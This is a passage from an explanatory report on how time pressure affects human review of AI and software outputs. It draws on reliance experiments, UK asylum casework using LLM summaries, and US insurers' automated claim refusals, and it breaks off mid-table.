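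The researchers scored reliance from 0 (keeping one's original estimate) to 1 (adopting the AI's). It rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown, a small change that may have been sensible. Averaging two independent estimates, often a good policy, would score about 0.5, and someone in a hurry has reason to give their own estimate less weight. The countdown raised the average error from 13.6 percentage points to 15.3 without AI, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 with it.

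Time pressure did not make these experts abandon correct judgements more often. For some genetic tests, it matters whether a sample contains at least 25% tumour cells. The experts moved from the right side of that threshold to the wrong side, in line with a wrong AI estimate, in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. Rosbach and colleagues report that these mistakes were larger under the countdown, at 28 points from the truth compared with 19. But with so few cases and such variable errors, the difference could easily be chance. Some experts might also have changed their minds without the AI, since two weeks had passed.

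Programmers seem to hand more work to AI when time is short. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave 40 freelance developers either one hour or four to build web applications with any AI tools they liked. The researchers estimated how many steps an average person would have needed without AI, then calculated the share that the tools saved. That share averaged 45% with one hour and 31% with four. Developers with one hour also reused the AI's output more directly, with less back-and-forth.

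The researchers were testing their new score and assumed that time pressure increases reliance, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. Simpler measures, such as the share of AI-written code that developers kept, did not differ significantly. Still, developers who handed over more work to the AI generally understood the finished program less well, which would matter if they later had to check it. Some who had used the AI to learn about an unfamiliar task were exceptions.

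### When hurried people ignore the machine

Some results suggest that time pressure can reduce deference. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately varied how long people had to reach their own answer and how long they then had to consider the AI's suggestion. The tasks involved spatial reasoning and estimating quantities. People followed the AI more when they had longer to consider its suggestion. The effect of the time they had to reach their own answer depended on the task.

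One explanation is that time pressure favours whichever answer a person already has. People in Cao and colleagues' experiment answered before seeing the AI's opinion, so the quickest option was to keep their own answer. In the alien puzzles, the AI's answer was there from the start, and accepting it was quickest. A reviewer whose file opens with a drafted decision is in the same position as the people solving those puzzles. The hotel reviews fit this explanation less well, since people answered those before seeing the AI's opinion too. But people barely beat chance at telling genuine reviews from fake ones, so they had little reason to defend their first answer.

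People may also reject recommendations from a machine they have come to distrust. In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues gave one group 25 seconds when the AI was unsure and 10 seconds when it was confident, without explaining why. In the 10-second cases, this group agreed with the AI 84% of the time, compared with 88% in groups that had an average of 17.5 seconds. The researchers suspect that people came to distrust the AI because they had time to examine its work only where it was weakest.

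People also differ in how readily they follow bad advice. Swaroop and colleagues found that those who followed a lot of it in the first ten minutes tended to keep doing so in the next ten, with or without timers. Personality questionnaires predicted this only weakly. The half who followed less bad advice outperformed both the AI alone and people working without it, even under time pressure. The other half generally did not beat the AI. This largely held when the researchers sorted people by their first ten minutes and scored them on the next ten, so it isn't just a result of defining good reviewers as those who made fewer mistakes.

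### Would more time restore the review?

If Ben Green is right that people can't reliably oversee algorithms, longer reviews would often help less than expected. Extra time helps only if reviewers use it to reject wrong outputs without also rejecting right ones. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that oversight works, and win public approval before adopting it.

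The second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, with 479 people, supports Green. It included questions that the AI answered incorrectly and with low confidence.

| Condition | Correct answers on these questions |
|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI's answer shown, 17.5 seconds | 36.4% |
| AI's answer shown, 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| AI's answer and its low confidence shown, 25 seconds | 43.8% |

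Seeing the AI's wrong answer hurt people's performance far more than having 7.5 fewer seconds. Extra time barely helped unless people also learned that the AI's confidence was low, and even then they did much worse than people who had never seen its answer.

People may also keep hurrying after the time pressure ends. In the smaller of the two alien experiments, people who had worked with a timer kept up roughly the same pace after it disappeared. They may have got better at the puzzles. But if they were hurrying out of habit, reviewers might take a long time to become careful again after an agency relaxed its targets.

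However, the better half of the participants in the alien experiment supervised the machine well, and radiologists working with AI have done well in breast-screening trials. The evidence supports Green's demand for proof better than it supports a general claim that people can't supervise machines. It also comes mostly from members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks with poor tools. In the student, alien and hotel experiments, the advice was wrong or second-best 40% to 50% of the time. Office software is usually more accurate, so its errors are rarer and may be easier to miss (the low-prevalence effect), but professional reviewers know far more about their cases.

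### Deciding before seeing the advice

If seeing the machine's recommendation is the problem, an agency could hide it until the reviewer has reached a view. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) tested a version of this with 393 people and a chatbot. Participants played city councillors deciding whether to accept a settlement from a company that had polluted the water. They had 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents and write an essay, which earned points for valid arguments and good use of sources.

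| When the chatbot was available | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

With the extra time, people who began on their own made about two more arguments that the chatbot had not given them, while people who had the chatbot from the start made almost none. At 30 minutes the groups' scores differed only as a trend, so the evidence that early access reduces the benefit of time is stronger than the evidence that it leads to worse essays. The chatbot made no mistakes in the researchers' tests, so the experiment measured independent thinking and not the ability to catch errors.

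Among people given 10 minutes, those who had to wait for the chatbot wrote the worst essays, and many said they could not use it effectively in the time left. An agency that told reviewers to decide before seeing the machine's recommendation but kept the same time budget might therefore make their work worse.

Showing advice late also slowed people down in the alien puzzles. Among people with timers, those who saw the recommendation only after answering took 55 seconds per puzzle, compared with 41 for those who saw it at once. They followed 44% of the bad recommendations instead of 59%, and their overall scores were about the same. The benefit may be concentrated in the people who defer most. In an exploratory analysis of a group who saw advice at varying points, late advice raised these people's accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%, but did little for the others. Swaroop and colleagues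 suggest adapting the timing to the person and the case.

Hiding the machine's answer can also cause people to miss good advice. Swaroop and colleagues cite research suggesting that experts may pay less attention to a recommendation after working through a case alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared people who saw a model's top two answers with people who answered smaller parts of the question without seeing them. On 122 low-confidence questions, seeing the answers raised accuracy by 17 percentage points where the model was right and made no significant difference where it was wrong. People who answered the smaller parts showed no such imbalance, but where the model was right, they were 25 points less accurate than the people who saw its answers.

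Forcing reviewers to pause is simpler than hiding the machine's advice from them. In the experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, people given 25 seconds caught more planted errors, and no one could move on early. But slowing people down did little in the baggage-search experiments, so a minimum time per case may work only when reviewers know how to use the time.

### What time can't supply

A reviewer needs time to read the evidence, reach an independent answer and carry out an override, but more time will not help much if the reviewer lacks the necessary information. In the first student experiment, 7 of the 28 predictions that the researchers left unchanged were also wrong, but people disagreed with only about a tenth of those 28, however long they had. They saw the same facts as the AI and had no obvious reason to reach a different answer. In the second experiment, the researchers showed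 people three facts that the AI lacked, such as how long each student studied. Even so, on questions where the AI was confident and wrong, people with 25 seconds and no AI help were right only 30% of the time. A benefits reviewer who sees the income figure but not the payslip could spend an hour on the file and still approve an income with a misplaced decimal point.

Extra time can't quickly make up for a lack of skill either. The pathologists with more experience relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. A new recruit with a longer time budget has more chance to think but may still not recognise what is wrong.

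In these experiments, people could reject the machine's advice with a click and did not have to justify themselves to a manager. But the Polish job-centre advisers feared punishment for changing a profile. More time per case would not have given them the authority to act on what they noticed, so the experiments may overstate how much extra time alone would achieve in an office like theirs.

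## UK asylum casework: decision targets, quality scores and AI summaries

Output targets, decision quality scores and the time saved by AI in UK asylum casework are all on the public record. Asylum is protection for people who risk serious harm from conflict or persecution in their own country. A Home Office decision-maker interviews the applicant, compares their account with official guidance on the country they left, and writes a decision to grant or refuse asylum.

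Wrongly refusing asylum can send someone back to the people they fled, or leave them waiting for an appeal. If a caseworker grants asylum to someone who doesn't qualify, the mistake may never be discovered, because the applicant has no reason to appeal.

### A target worked out from a deadline

In December 2022, the Prime Minister promised to clear the "legacy" backlog of asylum claims made before 28 June that year by the end of 2023. The plan was to double the number of decision-makers to 2,500 and triple their productivity to 12 stages a month each, where a stage is one completed interview or one decision.

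The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of asylum casework* (2024) describes how managers turned the promise into personal targets from March 2023. A spreadsheet divided the cases allocated to each office by its number of decision-makers, then by the weeks available.

This formula does not account for how long a case takes. If an office has 1,200 cases, 50 decision-makers and 12 weeks, each person must finish two cases a week, whether a case takes ten hours or thirty. Managers could lower the target for new staff, but staff said managers did not adjust it properly when an office moved on to claims that more often ended in refusal.

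Consultants from the firm Newton suggested giving each type of case a standard time and measuring output in hours, which would have amounted to an open time budget for each case. They told inspectors that the Home Office did not take the advice because of political pressure to count decisions.

Output rose from 4.2 stages per decision-maker in December 2022 to 10 in October 2023, still short of the target of 12. The Home Office had also introduced a two-hour limit for "straightforward" interviews, but staff said it applied to every interview in practice. None of the 11 interviews that inspectors sampled from this period had finished within two hours.

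### Fewer checks on more decisions

Technical specialists at the Home Office were supposed to re-examine a random 3.5% of decisions. They missed that target in every month from November 2022 to September 2023, when a senior manager put the share at 1.67%. Another manager said the checks were on hold so that the specialists could help new recruits. The specialists also began letting recruits work without full checks after three good decisions instead of five. The Home Office was checking few decisions while it had many new staff and rising decision targets.

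Withdrawals made up 22% of outcomes between June 2022 and October 2023, but Home Office data showed a formal quality check on only one of them. The Home Office closes a claim as withdrawn when the applicant withdraws it, or when the applicant's conduct, such as missing an interview, leads the department to treat it as withdrawn.

An internal review in February 2023 gave good reason to check more. It examined 49 claims that the Home Office had treated as withdrawn and found 28 unsatisfactory. In four cases, staff had sent the interview invitation and the letter about failing to attend on the same day.

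A withdrawal counts as an outcome but requires no reasoned decision, so it is an easy way to reduce the backlog. The multitask argument implies that staff will favour it. Managers told inspectors that withdrawals were "kicking the can down the road", because the applicants could return to the system.

### What the quality scores show

The Home Office scores decisions from 1 (best) to 5. Scores of 1 and 2 are satisfactory and allow only minor errors. A score of 3 means at least one significant error. Scores of 4 and 5 mean at least one "fail" error. A decision scores 5 if the outcome is probably wrong or the error concerns a matter such as safeguarding or security. The target is for 75% of decisions to score 1 or 2.

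*An inspection of asylum casework* (2026), by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, found that the main offices handling adults' claims had missed this target for more than two years.

| Period | Decisions sampled | Satisfactory (1–2) | Flawed, but outcome judged correct (3–4) | Judged wrong (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 – March 2024 | 998 | 45% | 48% | 7% |
| April 2024 – March 2025 | 3,069 | 51% | 42% | 7% |
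| November 2024 – October 2025 | 3,040 | 54% | 40% | 6% |

The National Audit Office's *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025) similarly reports significant or fail errors in 42% of sampled decisions in the year to May 2025. The Home Office's own analysis of the last period in the table found 62% of decisions satisfactory rather than 54%, and inspectors could not reconcile the two figures.

Most flawed decisions probably reached the right result. The quality scores imply that about one decision in 16 was wrong, but other checks suggest that the true share was higher. In late summer 2025, a central Home Office team examined 47 decisions to grant asylum and concluded that 37 were based on too little evidence and were likely to be incorrect. The inspectors point out that this was a single small exercise. Senior caseworkers also check the technical specialists' work, and they rated only 38%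 of the decision work they examined as satisfactory.

Staff also made mistakes in refusals. A Home Office unit reviews some refusals before they reach an appeal hearing, and 74% of those it withdrew in 2024 were incorrect or partly flawed.

Quality scores fell before the Home Office began piloting AI tools. Between July 2019 and December 2020, it met its 75% quality target in some quarters and narrowly missed it in others. By 2023–24 the score had fallen to 45%. The first AI pilot began in May 2024, and scores have risen slightly since then.

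### Rushed or badly prepared

Time pressure probably contributed to the decline, but the Home Office changed too many things at once for anyone to say how much. In 2023 it quickly hired more than 800 decision-makers without testing them for the skills the job needs. It also shortened their training, and 44% of the decision-makers who answered the inspectors' 2025 survey had received no mentoring.

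Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 decision-makers left, an annual rate of 42%, typically after about 11 months in the role. Managers told the National Audit Office that new staff take about seven months to become fully effective, so a typical leaver was fully effective for only about four months. The Home Office points out that turnover is still lower than in 2021, and it was falling in the first half of 2025–26.

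Interviews provide the clearest sign that time pressure itself does harm. When there was no time limit, 2.1% of interviews needed a second one, compared with 17.7% between October 2024 and June 2025. If each extra interview takes two hours, the increase adds about 19 minutes to the average claim, which cancels part of any time the limit saved. Poor interviewing by inexperienced staff also explains many of the repeats. But inspectors found decision-makers asking applicants to limit their answers, and an internal review in autumn 2024 found the same thing, with time pressure given as the reason.

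The Home Office disputes the inspectors' account of the limit. It says that since November 2024 it has allowed at least two and a half hours per interview, and up to three where necessary, and that the average interview lasted two hours and one minute.

In July 2025 the Home Office raised its productivity targets again, although none of the main offices was meeting its quality target. A time-and-motion study later supported the increase. Inspectors surveyed decision-makers that summer, and 252 answered the questions on targets and priorities:

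- 86% disagreed that the targets were at the right level.
- 84% thought senior managers prioritised quantity, 2% quality and 11% both.
- 77% disagreed that two hours were enough for a thorough interview.
- 70% wanted to leave the job within a year.

Staff chose whether to respond to the survey, and the targets had just gone up, so the results may over-represent the unhappiest staff. Senior managers told inspectors that quantity and quality mattered equally and that the targets were achievable.

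The Home Office began a quality improvement plan in March 2025, which includes coaching for decision-makers, stronger technical teams and central analysis of appeal results. It has also returned to stricter recruitment. The plan can't account for all of the improvement in quality scores, because the share of satisfactory decisions had already risen by 6 percentage points in 2024–25. Inspectors welcomed the plan but thought it dealt with individual problems and lacked an overall strategy. The Home Office has cut its routine sample of decisions from 3.5% to 2% and added a 2% sample of interviews.

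### The case for faster decisions

Faster decisions also helped applicants. The legacy backlog fell by 82% between June 2022 and November 2023, and the total number of people waiting for a first decision fell from 97,787 at the end of 2023 to about 58,500 in October 2025. According to the National Audit Office, long waits cause uncertainty and hardship, keep people out of work longer and make it harder for those granted asylum to integrate.

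Some of the speed came from sensible triage. The Home Office created a streamlined process, at first for five nationalities whose claims succeeded at least 95% of the time, and decided claims without an interview where it could. It granted asylum to more than 13,000 adults this way. A full interview would rarely have changed the result, since nearly all such claims succeed.

The rush also moved some of the backlog to the appeal courts, where new asylum appeals rose from about 8,000 in 2022–23 to more than 29,000 in 2023–24. The Home Office made more than four times as many first decisions in 2023 as in 2022, so appeals would probably have risen sharply even if quality had stayed the same. The rise is therefore not evidence that the quality of refusals fell.

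More decision-makers could in principle allow both speed and care, and they would cost little compared with delay. In 2024–25 the Home Office spent £367 million on asylum casework and about £3.4 billion on accommodation and support, excluding unaccompanied children. Spending 10% more on casework would cost about £37 million, or about 1% of the accommodation and support bill. The difficulty is finding and keeping suitable people.

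### The 2024 pilots

AI could also save decision-makers' time, and the Home Office later included automation and AI in its efficiency plans. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of two tools based on large language models. One summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other searches the official guidance on applicants' countries and summarises what it finds.

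| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Staff with the tool / without | 60 / 15, then 45 / 15 | 50 / 30 |
| Cases with the tool / without | 334 / 95 | 270 / 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |
| Survey answers analysed | 26 | 39 |

The 23-minute saving on transcripts implies that reviewing one took about 49 minutes with a summary and 72 without. The policy search saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 when staff wrote the decision. Staff recorded these times themselves, and the Home Office chose offices that were available rather than typical ones.

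Colleagues scored a sample of the decisions, and a similar share passed with and without each tool. The Home Office did not publish the sample size, so outsiders cannot tell how large a drop in quality the scoring might have missed.

Most users liked the summaries, and 65% wanted to keep using them. But only 42% thought they contained the right amount of information, and 23% (about six of the 26 survey respondents) were not fully confident in them. The summaries also gave no references to the transcript, so anyone who doubted a sentence had to search for the passage. Some users said they saved little time as a result.

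Technical specialists read every summary before the decision-maker saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. This precaution protected applicants, but it was also the pilot's main weakness as a test of human review, because the pilot could not measure whether a busy decision-maker would have caught the faulty summaries.

Suppose the tool writes 1,000 summaries, of which 90 are bad. In the pilot, specialists would remove all 90 and decision-makers would see the other 910. In everyday use, decision-makers see all 1,000. If they catch two thirds of the bad ones, 30 can still mislead them, and if they catch one third, 60 can. The pilot's quality scores would be the same in either case.

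Screening also flattered the time saving, because the 23 minutes leave out the time that specialists spent checking the summaries.

The evidence that staff did not rely too much on the summaries is also weak. It comes from interviews in which users said the tool had not influenced their decisions. People may not notice such an influence, particularly if it comes from a fact that the summary left out.

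### Summaries in everyday use

All asylum decision-makers got the policy search tool from July 2025. Their targets went up the same month, although inspectors do not link the two. The summaries followed in April 2026. The minister Alex Norris said that month, in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Routine quality checks assess whether decision-makers considered every document.

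Neither tool recommends granting or refusing asylum, but a summary that leaves out a threat or an arrest could still lead to the wrong decision if the decision-maker doesn't read the transcript carefully. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that a legal opinion commissioned by the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, criticised the lack of safeguards requiring staff to compare the AI's output with its sources.

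Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, sees a contradiction in the Home Office's position. The 23 minutes came from reviewing transcripts faster, so Illingworth argues that the saving exists only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This is slightly overstated, because someone returning to a case may need only a reminder, and users in the pilot did describe the summaries as a refresher. But someone who has never seen the transcript can't read it all with the same care and also save a third of the time. If managers raised targets to reflect the full 23-minute saving, these decision-makers would have to skim.

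The Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, collects ministers' answers and replies to freedom of information requests about the tools. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, but the figures come from the Home Office. They show that its experts checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* puts this at about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, so the share of summaries checked could be higher.

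Of the 203 summaries, 45 (22%) failed the first review. Experts reviewed 56 again and failed 30 of them, or 15% of the original sample. The Open Rights Group contrasts both figures with the 9% in the pilot, but the standards differed. In the pilot, specialists could remove a summary for missing information alone. A summary fails the live checks if it scores badly for consistency or isn't useful for understanding a case. Illingworth points out that leaving out important facts lowers a separate score, which can't cause a failure by itself. The failures may therefore include some accurate but unhelpful summaries, and some summaries that left out something crucial may have passed.

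Decision-makers can report problems to a feedback inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Even if staff had used summaries in only 10,000 cases, and 15% of those summaries were bad, they would have seen about 1,500 bad ones. They may have noticed and corrected many of them without reporting them. The small number of reports, like a low override rate, can't show whether the tool is accurate or its users are missing its errors.

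The policy search tool now gets less scrutiny than it did at first. In April 2026 Norris said expert testing was continuing, but by August another minister, Anna Turley, had confirmed that it had stopped. Staff also use AI that the Home Office has not approved for this work. In the inspectors' 2025 survey, 15% of decision-makers said they had used other AI tools, and inspectors found evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with those cases.

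The approved tools have not yet visibly increased output. The Open Rights Group calculated that the Home Office made about 42% fewer first decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. Changes in staffing or the mix of cases could explain both figures, so neither shows that AI slowed casework.

The Home Office told WIRED that trained caseworkers make all asylum decisions and that AI only helps them navigate interview records and policy information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). It also said it regularly monitors the tools and has committed to publishing updated evaluations. The Chief Inspector has asked the Open Rights Group for more information while choosing inspection topics for 2027, but will not confirm whether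 the tools are under consideration.

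## Approvals in seconds: health insurance claims and military targets

American health insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, but many states require one of the insurer's doctors to review the claim first. Typically, a nurse screens the claim and a doctor, called a medical director, decides it. Former executives of Cigna, one of the largest insurers, said that processing a refusal this way can cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna used to pay many small bills without checking them because the check would have cost more than the bill.

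### How PxDx refuses a claim

More than a decade ago, Cigna introduced a much cheaper way of refusing small claims, called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis").

1. After treating a patient, a clinic sends Cigna a claim with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis.
2. Software checks whether the diagnosis is on the list of those for which Cigna considers the procedure necessary. The list for vitamin D tests has more than 200 diagnosis codes.
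3. If the codes match, Cigna pays the claim automatically.
4. If they don't, the software adds the claim to a batch for a medical director.
5. The medical director signs the batch electronically, and Cigna sends out the refusals.

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of about 74 doctors over the two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that reviewing each refusal by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors.

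One medical director refused about 60,000 claims in one month. This figure gives an upper limit on the average review time that doesn't depend on the 1.2-second average. A month of 21 eight-hour days contains 604,800 seconds, so a doctor who did nothing else and took no breaks would have had about 10 seconds per claim.

The savings depended on keeping the review short. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. If each refusal had cost $200 to process the old way, the change would have lost more than $1 million a year. In the public agencies described earlier, a forecast saving could reduce the time for review, but Cigna could make this saving only because it paid for almost no review.

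Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. ProPublica doesn't report a minimum number of cases or a penalty for slowness, so the scorecard tracked productivity rather than setting a quota. Cigna says its medical directors have no incentive to refuse claims, and that the savings go to the employers and other clients whose plans it runs.

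### What an average of 1.2 seconds can prove

The time spent on a case can show what a reviewer didn't do. Nobody can open and assess a patient's medical record in 1.2 seconds, or even in 10. If the reported numbers are right, Cigna's doctors can't have made an individual medical judgement about most of these claims.

But the average doesn't show how the doctors divided their time. Suppose a doctor receives a batch of 250 claims for the same test, spends five minutes checking that Cigna's list reflects current medical evidence, and then signs them all. That doctor also averages 1.2 seconds per claim. If the decision depends only on whether a code is on the list, spending longer on each claim would add little. A former Cigna doctor described a less careful process to ProPublica: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

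The average also doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. A computer can correctly apply a sound rule in a fraction of a second, but the rule won't fit every patient. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had bone pain, and a blood test confirmed that the cause was a lack of vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill for the test. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although finding one would have required a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. The second doctor made an error of reasoning, so more time at the first stage might not have helped.

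Cigna called the reported time of 1.2 seconds inaccurate, but did not give another figure, in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides of a lawsuit summarised their cases. It said medical directors approved a refusal after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. That plausibly describes checking a code, but it doesn't include the patient's medical record.

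Cigna also says it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through it, and refuses less than 1% of all its claims this way. These figures are compatible with ProPublica's count of 300,000 refusals, which would be 6% of about 5 million claims checked. The review happens after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from getting care, and Cigna says that clinics in its network shouldn't bill patients for refused claims.

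In a July 2023 statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software and "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". Cigna is right that matching codes against a list isn't AI in the usual sense, but most programmers would call it an algorithm. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary. An outsider can inspect a list more easily than a neural network, but the label makes little difference to the quality of the review, because a doctor who signs an output without examining it adds nothing in either case.

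### The case against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that it had promised them decisions by a medical director but let software decide. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. Cigna had argued that it kept its promise because doctors used PxDx. The judge rejected the idea that software could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", because it conflicted with the plain language of the insurance plans.

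The ruling concerns what the plans mean. At this stage a court generally assumes that the patients' allegations are true, so the judge did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had rubber-stamped anything. The judge also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits, because the patients hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money.

The judge did look at evidence on one factual question, and Cigna won. A Cigna medical officer stated that PxDx had not been used to refuse the insurance claims of three of the six patients. The patients offered no evidence to the contrary, so those three could not continue with their legal claims about the software. Patients evidently find it hard to tell from outside which process was used to refuse their claims.

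By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed that the patients file their arguments for a class action by 29 October. The schedule then in force set the trial for 30 November 2027. The California court had not decided whether Cigna's reviews were lawful, and a similar case was under way in Connecticut. Some states have passed laws that require a clinician to make the decision.

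### A target for agreeing with the prediction

The allegations against UnitedHealth, another large insurer, are about agreement rather than speed. They concern Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US government's health insurance mainly for people over 65. Many patients leaving hospital need a few weeks of rehabilitation in a nursing home, and the insurer decides how many weeks to pay for.

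UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate the length of these stays. The Association of Health Care Journalists explains that the program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of 6 million. It then predicts what care the patient will need and when they will be ready to leave.

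Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the news site STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth had told its case managers to keep stays within 3% of the predicted number of days, and later within 1%. According to the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, employees who did not follow the predictions closely risked losing their jobs. That would make the target a quota on how far staff could disagree with the software.

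One of STAT's cases, reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, illustrates how narrow the margin was. The algorithm predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. Her insurer, a different company called Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day. For a stay of that length, a 3% margin is about 12 hours and a 1% margin is about 4 hours.

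STAT described the 1% as an overall target, which suggests that a case manager could extend one patient's stay by shortening another's, but this still left little room. If ten patients each had a predicted stay of 17 days, a 1% margin would allow 1.7 extra days for the whole group. One patient who needed another five days would take almost three times that, and the group would miss the target unless others went home early.

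More time per case would not loosen this limit. The override ceiling is different because it comes from a shortage of minutes, and an agency can raise it by hiring reviewers. A case manager with a whole day to review each patient's case could still grant only 1.7 days. Records of working time would therefore not reveal the problem.

UnitedHealth told STAT that the algorithm, nH Predict, was only a guide. Patients' families sued in 2023. A federal judge dismissed several of their claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith, which depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. When the families asked who had developed nH Predict, UnitedHealth objected that the question rested on the "faulty premise" that it uses the program to make coverage decisions.

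The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to produce much of the evidence that could settle the matter, including documents on whether the company designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, what savings it projected for care after a hospital stay, and how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations about that care. The company did not have to hand over the source code. The court expressly left open whether UnitedHealth used the program to make decisions.

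In May 2026 the same court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) postponed the deadlines for evidence and for seeking a class action. That summer UnitedHealth asked to add a new defence, more than a year after the deadline. The patients' side opposed the request in its August *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026).

### What the Senate investigators found

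In October 2024, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a staff report based on internal documents from UnitedHealthcare (UnitedHealth's insurance business), CVS and Humana. It mainly covered prior authorisation, in which the insurer decides, before the patient gets care, whether to pay for it.

In UnitedHealthcare's tests of one tool, the average time to review a request fell by six to ten minutes. The company still required the doctor or nurse to verify that the evidence was acceptable. Without the original review time or an error rate, it is unclear whether reviewers found the evidence faster or checked it less.

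In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested another model, which made reviews faster and also increased the share of requests that staff refused. According to the minutes of an internal committee, the extra refusals were due to evidence against approval that the first reviewers had missed. That explanation may be right, since software that finds the relevant page can make a reviewer both faster and more accurate. But the model could also have made staff too willing to refuse. To find out, the company would have needed independent doctors to re-examine the cases where the two reviews differed. The committee tentatively approved the model a month later.

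Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims* reports a 2018 estimate by CVS that it had saved more than $660 million by refusing requests for inpatient care. Such savings come mostly from not paying for care, and much less from spending less on reviewers' salaries. An insurer therefore has a financial reason to refuse care even if the review is slow and expensive.

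UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage plans 'intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits'*. In a letter to the company, Blumenthal (2025), the subcommittee's senior Democrat, noted that refusals rose while insurers were investing heavily in predictive technology. Insurers denied that the technology made the final decisions.

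The timing suggests a link, but the whole increase can't simply be attributed to nH Predict. The rates cover requests for admission, while the reported 1% target concerned how long patients stayed after admission. The rates also include rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, where naviHealth does not use nH Predict, according to a sworn statement in the Minnesota case. A UnitedHealthcare spokesperson said the report mischaracterised the company's clinical practices and ignored federal criteria that require greater scrutiny of this kind of care.

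In July 2026, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare that two new reports by the health department's inspector general closely matched the subcommittee's findings. *Blumenthal and Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, announced similar letters to CVS and Humana.

### Why appeals correct few mistakes

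Few patients appeal a refusal, which weakens any argument from an insurer that a quick first decision does little harm because patients can challenge it. Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. Many of the bills are for a few hundred dollars, and former employees said the company knew that many patients would rather pay than go through an appeal.

Patients who do appeal often win. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that patients and their doctors appealed 11.7% of the requests that Medicare Advantage insurers refused in 2023, and the insurers reversed 81.7% of the refusals that were appealed. Appeals therefore overturned fewer than one in ten of all refusals.

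The 81.7% covers only refusals that were appealed, so it is not an error rate for all refusals. The complaint against UnitedHealth makes a similar leap, alleging that nH Predict has an error rate of 90% on the grounds that more than 90% of appealed refusals are reversed. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If so, 1,000 refusals would lead to about two appeals, whose outcomes would be little evidence about the other 998.

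The invented figures below show how two very different insurers could have the same appeal results. In this example, every reversed refusal was wrong and every upheld one was right.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
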